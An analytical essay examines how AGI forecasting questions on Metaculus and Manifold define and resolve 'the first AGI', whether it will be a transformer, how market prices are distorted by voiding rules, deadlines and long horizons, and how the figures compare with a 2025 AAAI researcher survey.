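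Whether the first AGI is a transformer can depend on which event a forecasting question uses to identify it. Suppose a company announces in 2028 that its new transformer is an AGI. In 2031, a hybrid with only a few attention layers becomes the first system to fool expert judges in a two-hour conversation. In 2036, a network without any attention becomes the first to pass a full set of tests, one of which requires a robot. The first AGI is a transformer if the question relies on the company's announcement, but not if it requires the full set of tests. If it uses the conversation, the answer depends on how the person resolving the question classifies the hybrid.

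### The two Metaculus tests

Metaculus has an easier and a harder question about when general AI will arrive. The easier one was originally titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* and was later renamed *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020). Some early forecasts of "AGI" were therefore about a system that would now be called "weakly general" AI.

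Each question requires a single system to pass four tests. The table gives the easier tests in their long-standing form and the harder ones as they stood in March 2026.

| Ability | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A text-only Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Language and knowledge | 90% on a hard set of Winograd schemas | An average of 90% on MMLU |
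| Problem-solving | 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics section, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | 90% of interview-level programming problems from a benchmark called APPS, at the first attempt |
| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from instructions written for people |

Winograd schemas are sentences in which the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. In the harder Turing test, the judges must ask difficult questions designed to expose the machine.

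The model car is a 1:8 scale Ferrari 312 T4 or equivalent, and one successful demonstration is enough. This test is probably the most important for deciding which system is the first AGI, because a system that could do every office job would still fail if it couldn't control robot hands.

Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies Metaculus's harder question, including the rules on who decides. Metaculus can resolve both that question and the easier one after a direct demonstration, after a "confident credible statement" by the developers that their system meets the criteria, or after a vote by the question's author and two experts he chooses. Two of the three voters could therefore decide which system is the first AGI without anyone running the tests.

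The recorded date is the day the developers first described the system in public, which may be well before it passed. Suppose laboratory A announces a system in 2030 that passes in 2034, and laboratory B announces one in 2031 that passes in 2032. The question resolves in 2032 to B's system, with a recorded date of 2031, even though A's system was older and may have been able to pass all along.

A single "unified" system must also be able to pass all the tests. It should be able to explain its answers and report its progress while it builds the car, so a developer can't simply bundle four specialised programs together. This clause would probably exclude some composite systems, but it still allows an LLM that directs a separate robot controller.

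Metaculus has made the knowledge test easier. The older version required at least 75% in every subject as well as the average of 90%. A system that scored 91% in 56 subjects and 60% in the last would average 90.5%, so it would pass the current test but fail the old one. Manifold's description still contains the older version, but its market resolves according to Metaculus' criteria, so traders who rely on the description may have the wrong test in mind.

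On 15 March 2026, the harder question had a median of September 2032 from about 1,800 forecasters, according to a copy preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*. Metaculus' own list of AGI questions from 26 July 2026 showed a median of October 2032 from about 1,900 forecasters. For weakly general AI, the same list showed a median of 23 August 2028 from about 1,800 forecasters. Another copy from 2026 showed November 2030 for the harder question, so its median can apparently move by about two years in a short time.

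The gap between the two medians shrank from more than five and a half years in October 2025, when they were 17 October 2027 and June 2033, to just over four years by July 2026. Four years is still long enough for a new architecture to appear, so a forecaster could reasonably expect the first weakly general AI to be a transformer but be much less sure that the first general AI will be one.

### Is the harder test hard enough?

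Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* reflects its creator's worry that a rigid model, unable to develop new abilities for itself, might still qualify under the Metaculus question. The market stood at 76% in April 2026, but it had only seven traders and 77 mana of total trading, so the figure shows little more than that a few people share the worry.

The market will settle after the Metaculus question does. The market resolves No if its creator feels comfortable calling the system that satisfied the Metaculus question AGI, and Yes if that seems absurd. As a rough guide, the creator will consider whether some fundamental limitation stops the system from running a company, developing medicines or fighting a war, or whether it only needs more resources. If the creator is undecided, the market may settle at a percentage, probably the average opinion of a couple of AI safety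 researchers. The price is therefore not exactly the probability that the test is too weak. For example, a trader who expects a 62% chance of Yes, a 10% chance of No and a 28% chance of a settlement at 50% should value a share at 0.76 mana.

The worry is reasonable, because two of the four tests are fixed sets of questions from about 2021 and the other two allow a single successful demonstration. But the model car task makes the overall standard too strict for anyone who thinks intelligence doesn't require physical skill. If a system has never controlled a robot, Metaculus could pass over it even though most people call it AGI, then accept a later one that can build the car but can't learn a new job.

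### Does requiring a robot change the likely architecture?

Matthew Barnett's market on whether the first robotic AGI will use a transformer-like architecture stood at 29% in June 2025 and 31% in February 2026. It had eight traders both times, so the small rise means very little. According to Manifold, the winning system must be a single AI whose achievement is documented "near-uncontroversially", and its "main cognitive component" must be transformer-like.

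Recent robot-control models give no strong reason to expect a different architecture. Helix, which the robot maker Figure announced in February 2025, has two parts. A 7-billion-parameter vision-language model interprets the scene and instructions seven to nine times a second, and an 80-million-parameter transformer turns its output into movements 200 times a second. NVIDIA's GR00T N1, from March 2025, also combines a vision-language model with a diffusion transformer that generates the movements.

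One trader objected that a system made of several networks may have no meaningful "core". The objection hardly matters for Figure's Helix, because both of its networks are transformers. If Figure replaced the smaller network with a recurrent one, the larger network would still hold about 99% of the parameters, but the smaller one would make about 96% of the updates. The phrase "main cognitive component" better fits the larger network, since it interprets the instructions.

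Robots create a practical problem for standard attention. At 200 steps a second, an hour of assembly takes 720,000 steps, and a controller that compared each step with all the earlier ones would soon be too slow. Developers can limit the controller to recent observations and leave longer memory to the larger model, or add recurrent layers, which Barnett's definition allows alongside self-attention.

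The likely delay matters more than the robot's design. Suppose a trader gives an 80% chance that an AGI built in 2032 would be a transformer, and a 5% chance each year after that that another design permanently replaces transformers. If the first robotic AGI arrives in 2040, the chance that it is a transformer falls to about 53%. The market also resolves No by default in 2100, which lowers the price further. A trader could therefore accept a price of 31% and still think that robots and chatbots will use much the same networks.

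### The market that lost its creator

Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* was one of a series of markets, one for each year, by a user called RemNi. RemNi's description mentions reasoning, planning, learning quickly and learning from experience, but gives no test. In an early exchange on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2027?*, RemNi thought it was a mistake to require a physical body, and planned to stay close to the general consensus on what AGI means and add a list of criteria later. RemNi never added the list, and deleted the account.

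Daniel Reeves, a Manifold moderator, proposed that the whole series copy a market based on a long, adversarial Turing test. During this discussion, in April 2025, the market on 2026 was at 5% with 316 traders. Several traders disliked the idea, and some had bought NO partly because they thought RemNi would never accept a Turing test as proof. One pointed out that the leading laboratories train their models not to deceive people, so an AGI might fail the test for a year or two because it was honest. Another expected that judges who knew the usual weaknesses of AI would ask so many trick questions that they would reject many of the humans too.

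The main alternative was the "drop-in remote worker", the AI writer Leopold Aschenbrenner's phrase for an AI that an employer could use in place of a person working online. This definition is closer to what most people care about, but one trader objected that it was still weaker than RemNi's description, because an AI might replace a programmer on one project without learning quickly or from experience. Another trader replied that an AI able to do most remote jobs would very likely need continual learning.

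Reeves disclosed that he had bet heavily on NO in these markets. He expected the remote-worker standard to be harder to meet than the Turing test, so it favoured his bets. He said he leaned towards the Turing test so that nobody could accuse him of bias. The disclosure was to his credit, but choosing a definition of AGI to avoid suspicion is not much better than choosing one to favour his bets.

On 2 November 2025 another moderator, Stralor, tied the series to Reeves's own Manifold market, *In what specific year will we hit AGI?* If that market settles No for a given year and all earlier ones, RemNi's market for that year also settles No. If it settles Yes, the moderators will "dig into the nitty gritty" before deciding. The rule fits RemNi's demanding description, but it also helps anyone who holds NO.

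Reeves's market uses the remote-worker standard and explicitly excludes robotics. An AI that is both slower and more expensive than a person doesn't count. Reeves will not simply accept a developer's claim and intends to err on the side of disbelief. He trades in the market himself but promises to explain his reasoning, listen to objections and hand over the final decision if necessary. One trader sold their shares anyway because they didn't want to bet on a judgement call.

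Reeves opened the market before its definition of AGI was finished and warned people not to trade until it was settled. Another copy of the market, Manifold's *In what year will we have AGI*, makes a long Turing test a necessary condition. After traders objected, Reeves made the test neither necessary nor sufficient. He also considered a scale from Google DeepMind, whose "competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" levels correspond to the top half, top tenth and top hundredth of skilled adults. He hadn't chosen between these levels, and that choice alone could move the date of the first AGI by years.

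The market on 2026 almost certainly resolved No, although no copy shows the settlement. It had 341 traders and was priced at 1.1% on 1 November 2025, the day before Stralor's ruling. The market for the following year was trading at 3% in May 2026, which would make no sense if moderators had accepted that AGI arrived in 2025. The baseline market was still open in June, with 72 traders, according to Accrue's *Manifold Creator*.

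Under the same rule, traders on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2028?* put the chance at 15% in May 2026, and a copy of *Will we get AGI before 2029?* from April shows 29%. These prices reflect both traders' forecasts about AI and their guesses about what a few moderators will accept. They also predate GPT-6 Astra, which gave people arguing about definitions a real system to discuss.

### Is GPT-6 Astra the first AGI?

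OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Three days later, Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, posted that AGI had arrived. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* reports Gary Marcus' reply that Huang had given no evidence or definition.

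Marcus was right about that, and Huang's company profits from enthusiasm about AI. But Forrester also accuses the critics of moving the goalposts. Marcus helped develop a definition of AGI but then argued from ten requirements in a bet, and Forrester thinks several of those requirements describe something closer to superintelligence. Both sides would have found it harder to choose a definition that suited them if they had agreed on what would count as AGI before Astra appeared.

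Brockman pointed to Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, which was 99.9% with one harness and 62.7% with another. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh objects that this benchmark measures only fluid intelligence and the ability to adapt efficiently. He doubts there will ever be a single test for AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and does not claim that Astra has this ability. The benchmark's games follow fixed rules and have definite goals, unlike most of the problems people face at work.

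Other triggers were already in use when Astra appeared. The prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket used an announcement of AGI by OpenAI, and The Information reported that they put the chance of one in the following year at 11% to 15%. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will any national government publicly declare that Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025) required a government declaration by 31 July 2026. Manifold's *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* uses a score that weights ten abilities equally, on which GPT-4 reached 27% and GPT-5 58%.

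Manifold's *What will be true about the first AGI* resolves after a publicly available AI passes the Turing test from a bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor. One of the possible answers is that this AI will be GPT-6. For Manifold's *What will be the first year that a poll majority says had*, the creator polls people at the start of each year on whether AGI existed the previous year.

| Trigger | Would Astra meet it? |
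|---|---|
| A senior executive at the developer says AGI has arrived | Yes |
| OpenAI announces AGI as a company | Arguable |
| Metaculus' weakly general AI | Cannot be judged from public evidence |
| Metaculus' first general AI | Not on public evidence, mainly because of the robot test |
| Barnett's robotic AGI | No |
| Reeves's remote worker | Unclear |
| Score above 95% on the ten abilities | Unknown without a credible score |
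| Kurzweil and Kapor's Turing test, with public access | Available to the public, but no known pass |
| A government declaration by 31 July 2026 | No, because Astra came out too late |
| A majority in the poll | To be decided in early 2027 |

Whether OpenAI has announced AGI depends on how a judge treats Brockman's caution. He spoke for himself at a company briefing, and a president's personal belief is not quite a corporate statement. An announcement would also be a poor guide to the technology. *Forecasting AGI*, a February 2025 comparison of these markets, suggests that OpenAI might announce AGI to promote its products.

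Brockman's statement doesn't meet Metaculus's standard, because a developer has to state confidently and credibly that the system meets the listed criteria, and he made only a general claim about AGI. OpenAI advertised Astra's abilities in computer use, programming, cybersecurity, science and professional work, none of which involves physical assembly. Axios reports that Astra can design an animated car transmission on a screen, but the harder Metaculus question requires assembling a physical model car.

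It is harder to judge whether Astra meets the conditions of the easier question. Its success with unfamiliar games suggests that it could learn *Montezuma's Revenge*, but that is only a prediction. The SAT condition is even harder to judge, because a modern model has probably seen far more than ten SAT exams in its training data, and only OpenAI could check. An administrator who applied the condition literally might have to reject Astra for having seen too many exams, even though it could pass the SAT easily.

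The remote-worker standard requires evidence about real jobs, and according to Axios it is not yet clear how well Astra does advanced work without critical errors. Cost could also matter. ARC Prize spent about $18,800 on the run that scored 99.9%, and paid its human players roughly $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. That $18,800 would have paid for nearly 1,500 human attempts, far more than the number of games in the set. People were therefore much cheaper at these games, though Astra could still be good value for work where human experts charge hundreds of dollars an hour.

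The ten-ability score is probably the fairest of these triggers, because researchers fixed the definition before Astra came out. It is also demanding, since each ability is worth ten points and a system with full marks in nine and 40% in the tenth would score 94% and fail. Someone has to publish a credible score within six months of a model's release, which for Astra means by early March 2027. TNW reports that OpenAI revised five of its published figures after the launch, which is a good reason for outsiders to do the scoring.

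Astra might be too late to be the first AGI. A trader on RemNi's market for the following year linked a *Nature* article from 2 February 2026 arguing that AI already had human-level intelligence. If a judge accepted that argument, the first AGI would be an earlier model, and people would have to agree on which one. The yearly poll might not settle which model was first either, since a majority could agree that AGI existed in 2026 without choosing between Astra and its rivals.

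If a judge chose Astra as the first AGI, Barnett's deep-learning question would be easy to settle. The market on whether the first AGI will be a transformer would be harder to settle, because its judge would have to rely on OpenAI's description of the model.

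## What the forecasts mean and how far they can be trusted

Every scaled-up transformer language model is a transformer, and every transformer is a deep-learning system. So if every question used the same criteria for when the first AGI has arrived, forecasts would have to make it at least as likely to be a deep-learning system as a transformer, and at least as likely to be a transformer as a scaled-up transformer language model.

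The collected figures do follow this order.

| Claim about the first AGI | Probability | People | Date of copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is based on deep learning | 95% | 274 forecasters | November 2025 |
| It is a transformer | 44% | Not shown | February 2026 |
| Tweaking current LLMs leads to it | 19% | 27 traders | May 2026 |
| Scaling transformers is enough | 7% | 9 traders | May 2026 |

But this check is very easy to pass, because any price for transformers between 7% and 95% would have passed it. The 19% also doesn't strictly belong in the sequence, since an LLM built from state-space layers could satisfy the tweaking market without being a transformer.

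The figures are less consistent across questions that make nearly the same claim, which is a harder test. The two transformer options in Manifold's market about "the last technology" added up to 57%, 13 points above the price on the main transformer market. Barnett's market on robotic AGI was 13 points below the main market, even though it defined a transformer more broadly.

Different triggers can explain such a reversal. Without contradicting themselves, someone might give an 85% chance that the first AI able to do a remote job will be a transformer, but only an 80% chance that the first AI able to assemble a model car will use deep learning at all, because they expect the car to take another 40 years. Small differences in wording can lead people to expect two triggers many years apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a survey of AI researchers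 in which the median date for the full automation of labour differed by more than 69 years from the median date for machines that could carry out most human professions.

If both questions were on Manifold with the same trigger and the same rule for voiding, traders would quickly remove a real inconsistency. Suppose deep learning stood at 50% and transformers at 60%. A YES share on deep learning and a NO share on transformers would cost 0.50 + 0.40 = 0.90 mana, and at least one would pay out whatever the first AGI was. Buying the pair would guarantee a profit of at least 0.10 mana, and the purchases would raise the price of deep learning and lower that of transformers until the inconsistency was gone. Nobody can make this trade between Manifold and Metaculus, because Metaculus has no shares to buy.

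Subtracting one crowd forecast from another is risky even when the same people answered both questions. Suppose three forecasters put the chance that the first AGI will use deep learning at 95%, 95% and 70%, and the chance that it will be a transformer at 90%, 40% and 30%, in the same order. The medians are 95% and 40%, so subtracting them gives a 55% chance of a deep network of some other design. But subtracting each person's two forecasts gives 5%, 55% and 40%, with a median of 40%.

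### How voiding changes a price

Manifold's transformer market is supposed to be void if no AGI arrives by 2049. This rule tends to raise the price, because it excludes the cases in which transformers have had the most time to go out of use.

Suppose a forecaster divides the future into three periods.

| When AGI arrives | Chance | Chance that it is, or would be, a transformer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
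| By 2035 | 40% | 70% | 28% |
| 2035–2049 | 40% | 30% | 12% |
| Later or never | 20% | 10% | 2% |

Over all cases, the chance of a transformer is 28 + 12 + 2, or 42%. If a market is void when 2049 passes without an AGI, the last row is excluded and the correct price is 40 divided by 80, or 50%. If it resolved No instead, the correct price would be 40%. A forecaster with one set of beliefs should therefore give three different answers to what looks like the same question.

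A price on the void market can also be converted into a probability over all cases. If traders shared this forecaster's views about AGI after 2049, a price of 44% would correspond to 0.8 × 44% + 0.2 × 10%, or about 37%.

The price can also change when only the expected date has changed. Suppose the forecaster moves 20 points of probability from the earliest period to the middle one. The chances become 20%, 60% and 20%, and the correct price of the void market falls from 50% to 40%, even though the forecaster's view of transformers in each period hasn't changed. A shift like this could explain the fall from 51% to 44% in February 2026 as easily as thin trading could.

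### How a deadline changes a price

A deadline that resolves a market No has the opposite effect. Manifold shows a 2030 closing date beside the tweaking market's 19% price, so a reader could easily take the price as a 19% chance of an LLM-based AGI by 2030.

Suppose the chance of any AGI by 2030 is 25%. LLMs would then account for 19 of those 25 percentage points, so if AGI did arrive by 2030, the chance that the first one was LLM-based would be 76%. The low probability given to LLM-based AGI by 2030 would therefore mostly reflect doubt that any AGI will arrive by then.

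The result depends heavily on the 25% chance of AGI by 2030. If that chance were 20%, the same price would imply a 95% share for LLMs, and if it were 40%, the share would be about 48%. Manifold's market on AGI before 2029 stood at 29% in April 2026, and the chance by the end of 2030 can't be lower than that. The share for LLMs would then be at most about 66%, provided the two groups of traders meant the same thing by AGI, which they probably didn't.

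A bigger problem with the 76% is that the market's creator promised to extend the market, so traders have to guess whether 2030 is the real deadline. Suppose a trader sees a 12.5% chance that an LLM-based AGI arrives by 2030 and a 10% chance that it arrives later. A YES share is worth 0.125 mana if the market closes on time and 0.225 if it stays open. If the trader puts the chance of an extension at 65%, the share is worth 0.19. With a 25% chance of any AGI by 2030, that price implies a 76% chance that an AGI arriving by then is LLM-based, but the trader believes the chance is 50%. The 76% is therefore an upper estimate that holds only if traders ignored the promise.

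### Money tied up for decades

A market price may not match the probability that traders actually assign to an event that could be decades away, because anyone who buys a share can't use the money for anything else until the market settles or they find a buyer. The calculations so far have assumed that the two match.

Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, modeled how traders' preference for money now over money later affects prices. In their model, b is the amount a trader wants back later for each unit given up now. A trader should buy a Yes share at price p only if their probability for Yes is above p × b, and should bet on No only if it is below 1 − (1 − p) × b. A trader whose probability is between these two values should stay out.

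If b is 1.1 and the price is 0.80, buying YES makes sense only for someone who thinks the chance is above 88%, while buying NO makes sense for anyone who thinks it is below 78%. YES buyers need an advantage of eight points and NO buyers only two, because a YES share costs four times as much as a NO share. More YES buyers than NO buyers therefore stay away, and the price drifts down towards 50%. At a price of 0.20 the effect reverses, and the price drifts up.

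The effect grows quickly with time. A trader who wants a 5% annual return and gives transformers a 60% chance should buy at 0.44 only if they expect AGI within about six years. Even if they were certain that the first AGI will be a transformer, they should not buy if they expect to wait more than 17 years, and the market may stay open for 23. These figures assume that traders hold their shares until the market resolves, but they can sell early, and for a long time Manifold had a loan system that returned some of their mana. Mana earns no interest in a bank, although a trader can use it on a market that settles next month.

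Page and Clemen tested the model on more than 500,000 transactions in 1,787 prediction markets. Prices were fairly accurate for events near in time, but for distant events they were too low for likely outcomes and too high for unlikely ones. *Prediction Markets Are Structurally Inaccurate When Forecasting Democratic Decline* puts the bias at 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points for markets with more than 100 days left. Only unusually patient traders could profit from the bias, which helps explain why it lasted.

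A more recent experiment found a much smaller bias. In *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, Maresca (2026) had language models trade in simulated markets that settled after either four days or two years. The traders had the same amount of information in both cases, and Maresca knew the true probability, so he could isolate the effect of the delay. The longer delay added only 0.72 points of bias, whereas an earlier theoretical model had predicted about six. It had a larger effect on participation, as the traders committed 75% of their wealth to the four-day markets but only 17% to the two-year ones. When Maresca paid interest on their positions, the share in the two-year markets rose to 62%.

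The small bias is only slightly reassuring about AGI markets, because language models tend to trade more rationally than people do, and two years is short compared with the wait until 2049. In real markets, unlike in the simulation, more distant events are also harder to know about. The result on participation seems more relevant, because most of the Manifold markets on AGI design have few traders. Two real-money platforms now pay interest on open positions, Kalshi since October 2024 and Polymarket since September 2025, but no market has run long enough since then to show whether this works over a decade.

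If the bias does affect Manifold, it affects the low prices most. A price of 44% is already close to 50%, so the bias could have changed it only slightly. If the bias raised the figure for tweaking LLMs by 4.7 to 10.9 points to reach 19%, the undistorted figure would be about 8% to 14%. The 7% for scaling transformers could easily be too high as well.

Page and Clemen also discuss a bias in which people start from equal chances for each listed option and tend to adjust too little, so the forecast depends on how the question divides up the possibilities. The market on "the last technology" lists four options, two of which involve transformers. Equal chances would give transformers 50%, and the actual total was 57%. If the creator had split the change of paradigm into three options, transformers would have started at two options out of six, or 33%, and their total might well have been lower.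 With nine traders, it is hard to rule out that much of the 57% came from how the options were divided.

### What a Metaculus forecaster stands to gain

Metaculus forecasters stake no money, so they have no financial reason to avoid distant questions, and such avoidance doesn't push their forecasts towards 50%. But they gain very little from forecasting these questions well.

The *Scores FAQ* explains that all Metaculus scores are based on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. This rule is "proper", meaning that forecasters get the best average score by entering what they believe. On the site's Baseline scale, a forecast of 50% always scores zero. A forecast of 80% scores +68 if the answer is Yes and −132 if it is No, while a forecast of 99% scores +99 or −564.

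The site then averages the score over the whole period from a question's opening to its scheduled close. If the question resolves early, every day after that counts as zero. Without the zeros, people could exploit questions that can only resolve Yes early and No late. But Barnett's deep-learning question is open for almost 80 years, so if it resolves early, zeros could make up most of the average.

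Suppose a user forecast 95% at the start of 2026 and the question resolves Yes at the start of 2035. A forecast of 95% scores about 93 points, but it counts for only nine of the 80 years, so the user gets about 10.5. If the user actually believes the probability is 99%, raising the forecast to match would add about 0.7 points if the answer is Yes and subtract about 26 if it is No. On average, the user would gain roughly 0.4 points from the change, after waiting nine years.

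The scoring rule gives a user who thinks about the question no reason to enter a false number, but it also gives almost no reason to return and update the forecast. A person who entered 60% in 2020 has gone six years without a score and may never return. Metaculus recognises that users may score poorly for lack of time to update rather than poor judgement, and it ranks long questions separately. That is sensible, but Metaculus still can't rank users on a question that hasn't resolved.

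The easiest strategy is to copy the community prediction, which usually beats most of the individuals behind it and so earns a decent score. To prevent this, Metaculus hides the prediction at first on many questions. It normally sets the "spot" score for the moment it reveals the prediction, and on Barnett's question that time was listed as 9 June 2020, two days after opening. Nearly all 274 forecasters could therefore have seen the community prediction before they entered their own. Some surely worked out an answer independently, but the 95% forecast is much weaker evidence than it would be if all 274 had answered without seeing it.

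### The record so far

Metaculus has a reasonable record on questions that have resolved, but most of those questions were short-term. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* found only eight questions with a forecast from five years before they resolved. That is far too few to tell whether distant events that Metaculus users consider 95% likely happen 95% of the time.

Forecasting sites have a weaker record on AI than their general reputation might suggest. By one count of resolved yes-or-no questions, the community prediction averaged a Brier score of 0.207. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so perfect foresight scores 0 and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. Someone who always gave the correct answer a probability of about 55% would have scored the same as the community.

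Experts don't have a better record. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, because it has not happened yet. It also shows that expert opinion is unstable. The median date AI researchers gave for human-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 in a 2022 survey to 2047 in a 2023 survey.

The arrival of AGI won't fill this gap. Checking whether 95% forecasts are accurate requires many separate events, and the same event will largely settle the questions on deep learning, transformers and LLMs. If the first AGI is an enlarged version of today's chatbots, several of these questions will resolve Yes together, which is closer to one successful forecast than to several. Even a Yes on deep learning would barely show whether the crowd's median or its mean was the better forecast, because a forecaster at 95% gave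 that result only about 1.1 times the probability that one at 85% did.

### The AAAI survey

In 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed AI researchers in its community, and the result appears to contradict the Metaculus forecast directly. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

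AAAI (2025) received answers from 475 people, about 20% of them students. Two-thirds gave a university as their main affiliation and 19% a corporate research laboratory. Just over half were in North America. The respondents know the field well, but the sample leans towards academics, and companies build most of the largest models.

Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions about. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI. So the 76% figure probably reflects the views of people interested in AGI, and it may be based on far fewer than 475 people.

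Some press reports described the finding too narrowly. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* presented the question as one about scaling up large language models. "Current AI approaches" also covers methods such as image models and reinforcement learning, so respondents who rejected scaling were rejecting it for a broader set of methods.

The survey asked whether scaling existing methods would be enough. Barnett's question is whether the first AGI will be based on deep learning. A researcher could easily hold the following views:

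| Route to the first AGI | Chance |
|---|---|
| Scaling current approaches | 15% |
| Deep learning with important new ideas | 45% |
| Neural networks joined to symbolic programs | 35% |
| No deep learning | 5% |

A researcher could tell AAAI that scaling is unlikely to succeed and still forecast 95% for deep learning on Metaculus, provided that a neural network joined to a symbolic program counts as deep learning. The same researcher's forecast would fall to 60% if it doesn't count.

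AAAI's results on symbolic AI are harder to reconcile with the 95% forecast. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought human-level reasoning would need at least 50% symbolic techniques, and 24.8% thought it would need 75% or more. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) reports that 84% considered neural networks alone insufficient for AGI. A system that is mostly hand-written logic, with a neural network to read the input, would contain deep learning but hardly be based on it. If the 24.8% are right, Barnett's question could well resolve No.

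It is unclear what respondents meant by 50%, though. They might have been thinking of lines of code, computing time or the importance of each part, and AlphaGeometry shows that these measures can differ widely. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* cites AlphaGeometry as a successful example of "neurosymbolic" AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic methods. It also counts an LLM that writes a Python program to solve a problem as neurosymbolic, because programming languages are symbolic. By that standard, many of today's chatbots are already neurosymbolic, and a respondent could expect a system to do a lot of symbolic work even if its only trained part was a transformer.

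Researchers who doubt scaling also disagree about what should replace it. LeCun has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with neural-network learning, according to Scientific American. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks adding hand-made symbolic parts is "probably a mistake". Researchers with such views could reject scaling in the survey and still be very confident in neural networks.

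The 76% is also the share of respondents who answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely", not a probability. If they meant 20% on average, and everyone else meant 60%, the average probability that scaling would succeed would be about 30%. Manifold prices for similar claims are lower, at 19% for tweaking LLMs and 7% for scaling transformers. So AAAI's respondents were, if anything, less sceptical than Manifold traders a year later.

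The delay between them makes the comparison rough. AAAI published its results in March 2025, when reasoning models had been on sale for about six months. A respondent who didn't count those models among "current AI approaches" then would find it hard to exclude them now, and so might give scaling a better chance without having changed their mind about the networks of 2024.
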